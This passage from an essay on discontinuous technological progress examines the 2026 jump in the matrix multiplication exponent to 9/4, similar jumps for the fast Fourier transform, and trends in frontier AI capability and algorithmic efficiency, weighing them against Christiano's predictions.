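Someone forecasting in 2024 would surely have used the recent rate, since progress had been slow for more than thirty years. Using an exponential instead of a straight line makes little difference here. If the excess above 2 was shrinking by a steady percentage, the jump equals about 1,200 years of progress. But the jump was less than half as large as the one in 1981, when Arnold Schönhage lowered the exponent from 2.78 to 2.52.

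The matrix multiplication exponent is a logarithmic measure, so its record is easy to compare with Christiano's guess that about 10 percent of algorithmic progress comes in big jumps. Strassen's first step made up 26 percent of the fall from 3 to 2.25, Schönhage's 34 percent and OpenAI's 16 percent. Together, these three steps account for about three-quarters of the progress, while everything achieved between 1990 and the summer of 2026 accounts for less than 1 percent.

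### Why the record moved slowly and then suddenly

The slow progress after 1990 came from refining one approach. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) notes that every improvement in the past 40 years relied on the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986. In its recent form, the method turns the search for a better exponent into a large optimization problem. In 2015, theorists showed that even broad generalizations of the method could not bring the exponent below about 2.308.

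Dupont and colleagues applied far more computing power to this problem in August 2026. They increased the number of adjustable parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million and used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that rewrites programs, to improve their search procedure. The exponent fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. That drop would have taken a little over a year at the old rate and took about two, so a well-equipped team using modern AI with the old method stayed on the trend. Zadeh then lowered the record by another 0.00002 in a paper dated October 6, 2026, the same day OpenAI released its proof of 9/4.

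OpenAI's system started from the multiplication of polynomials instead. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, reworked the proof into an explicit algorithm. Its basic trick computes c + 2 products of polynomials with only c multiplications, where c is a whole number that one can choose. In exchange, the polynomials get slightly longer. Repeating the trick many times gives a method for multiplying matrices whose exponent can come as close as one likes to:

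(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 3 the formula gives 2.69, worse than Schönhage's result. With c = 5 it gives 2.49, and with c = 10 it gives 2.367, better than anything the laser method had achieved. As c grows, the two logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, so the formula approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

The method therefore has mediocre versions, as early transistors did, but anyone who finds the trick can go from a mediocre version to the best one by making c larger, without further research. OpenAI's first result with polynomials, in late September, was an exponent of 2.258. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) dates the proof of 9/4 to early October.

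Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) showed in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that these ingredients can't give an exponent below 9/4. In November OpenAI proved that no other method can either, so the record can't be improved further. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues were often extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. Many experts thus expected even more room for improvement than there was, but this didn't help them find the improvement that was possible.

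Aaronson describes a similar case from the same weeks. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N steps for N measurements, and nobody had improved on that since the 1960s. In October OpenAI lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to barely below 1, and in November to one half, again with a proof that no lower power is possible. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, the size of the jump in years can't be calculated.

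### Was matrix multiplication heavily researched?

Lowering the matrix multiplication exponent is a famous, well-studied problem, and theorists worked on it directly, so it was not neglected in the way that the altitude of artillery shells was. But few people worked on it at any one time. Only nine people produced the records that Zadeh lists for 2010 to 2025. Others certainly tried and failed, but the whole effort must have been tiny compared with research on computer chips.

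This makes it a doubtful counterexample to the steady-effort claim, because Christiano expects jumps in small fields, and a field with a few active specialists is small. The case does count against a looser version of the claim, that a problem stops producing surprises once clever people have studied it for fifty years. Pass's proof is self-contained, and several of its standard tools date from around 1980, so specialists could probably have found the new approach decades earlier. Most people who set records were refining the laser method, which kept yielding small, publishable gains.

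Whether AI was a surge of effort depends on which effort one counts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal frontier model, one of the company's most advanced AI systems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If the exponent result did too, this particular problem may have taken very little effort.

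Dividing research spending by the average graduate's wage would then show almost no extra effort, because this measure counts work by its cost. But the amount of competent mathematical reasoning available for every open problem had risen enormously within a year or two. If a surge is defined as any tenfold rise in effort within five years, there was a surge by the second measure but not by the first.

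The case fits the new-use claim more clearly. OpenAI's model came from a huge program of research on general AI and was applied to a task that human specialists had dominated. However, matrix multiplication is well known among the 4,000 problems partly because the model solved it. To avoid this selection effect, a fair count of jumps would also include the problems on which the model made no progress.

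An exponent is also a poor measure of practical speed. It describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become extremely large, and ignores any constant factor. Going from 2.3713 to 2.25 would cut the work for matrices with 10,000 rows by a factor of about three if the constants were equal, but Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing. For engineers, who care how long a multiplication takes on a real chip, the 2026 result was not a jump.

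### Frontier models

The largest AI systems are a better test of what happens when spending is high. In 2021 Christiano thought deep learning, the approach behind AlexNet and AlphaGo, was already turning into a normal industry. He said new ideas increasingly helped only as much as making a model modestly larger, and big surprises were becoming rarer. If he was right, progress should have become smoother as investment grew.

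Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. It reported in December 2025 that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, but no single model scored far above the trend. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress would be continuous, though a forecast that extended the 2022–2023 trend would have underestimated later scores by a growing margin.

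Progress on one ability can be more uneven than progress on an index, which averages many abilities. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear.

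AI improves so fast that a seven-month jump can be a large step, even though AI Impacts' survey includes jumps of centuries. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. On a metric that grows this fast, a model seven months early is 2.8 times better than forecast. If ships had beaten their forecast by the same factor in 1858, the jump would have been about 240 years. At sixfold growth a year, a ten-year jump would require a model 60 million times better than forecast, so the absence of ten-year jumps among frontier models gives almost no evidence of how even their progress is.

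A company or government preparing for a new model needs to know how much more it can do than expected, and how soon others will have the same ability. When progress is fast, a model can far exceed expectations even if others catch up within a few months.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon also scored above the trend on the laboratory's internal index, which had been rising at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind credited more computing power and greater investment, and reported no significant acceleration from using AI in its own research. In November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains. If the October explanation is right, a rise in effort produced a better model than expected. Frontier AI can't cleanly test the steady-effort claim, because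 spending on it has been growing very quickly and has never settled at a high, stable level.

A smooth trend need not come from many small discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) examines an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others would add less than another tenfold.

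Most of the explained gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used in training, from modest on a small model to enormous on a very large one. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but its benefits arrived gradually as companies paid for larger models. A single invention could therefore have produced years of apparently steady progress in efficiency, at a pace set by heavy spending.
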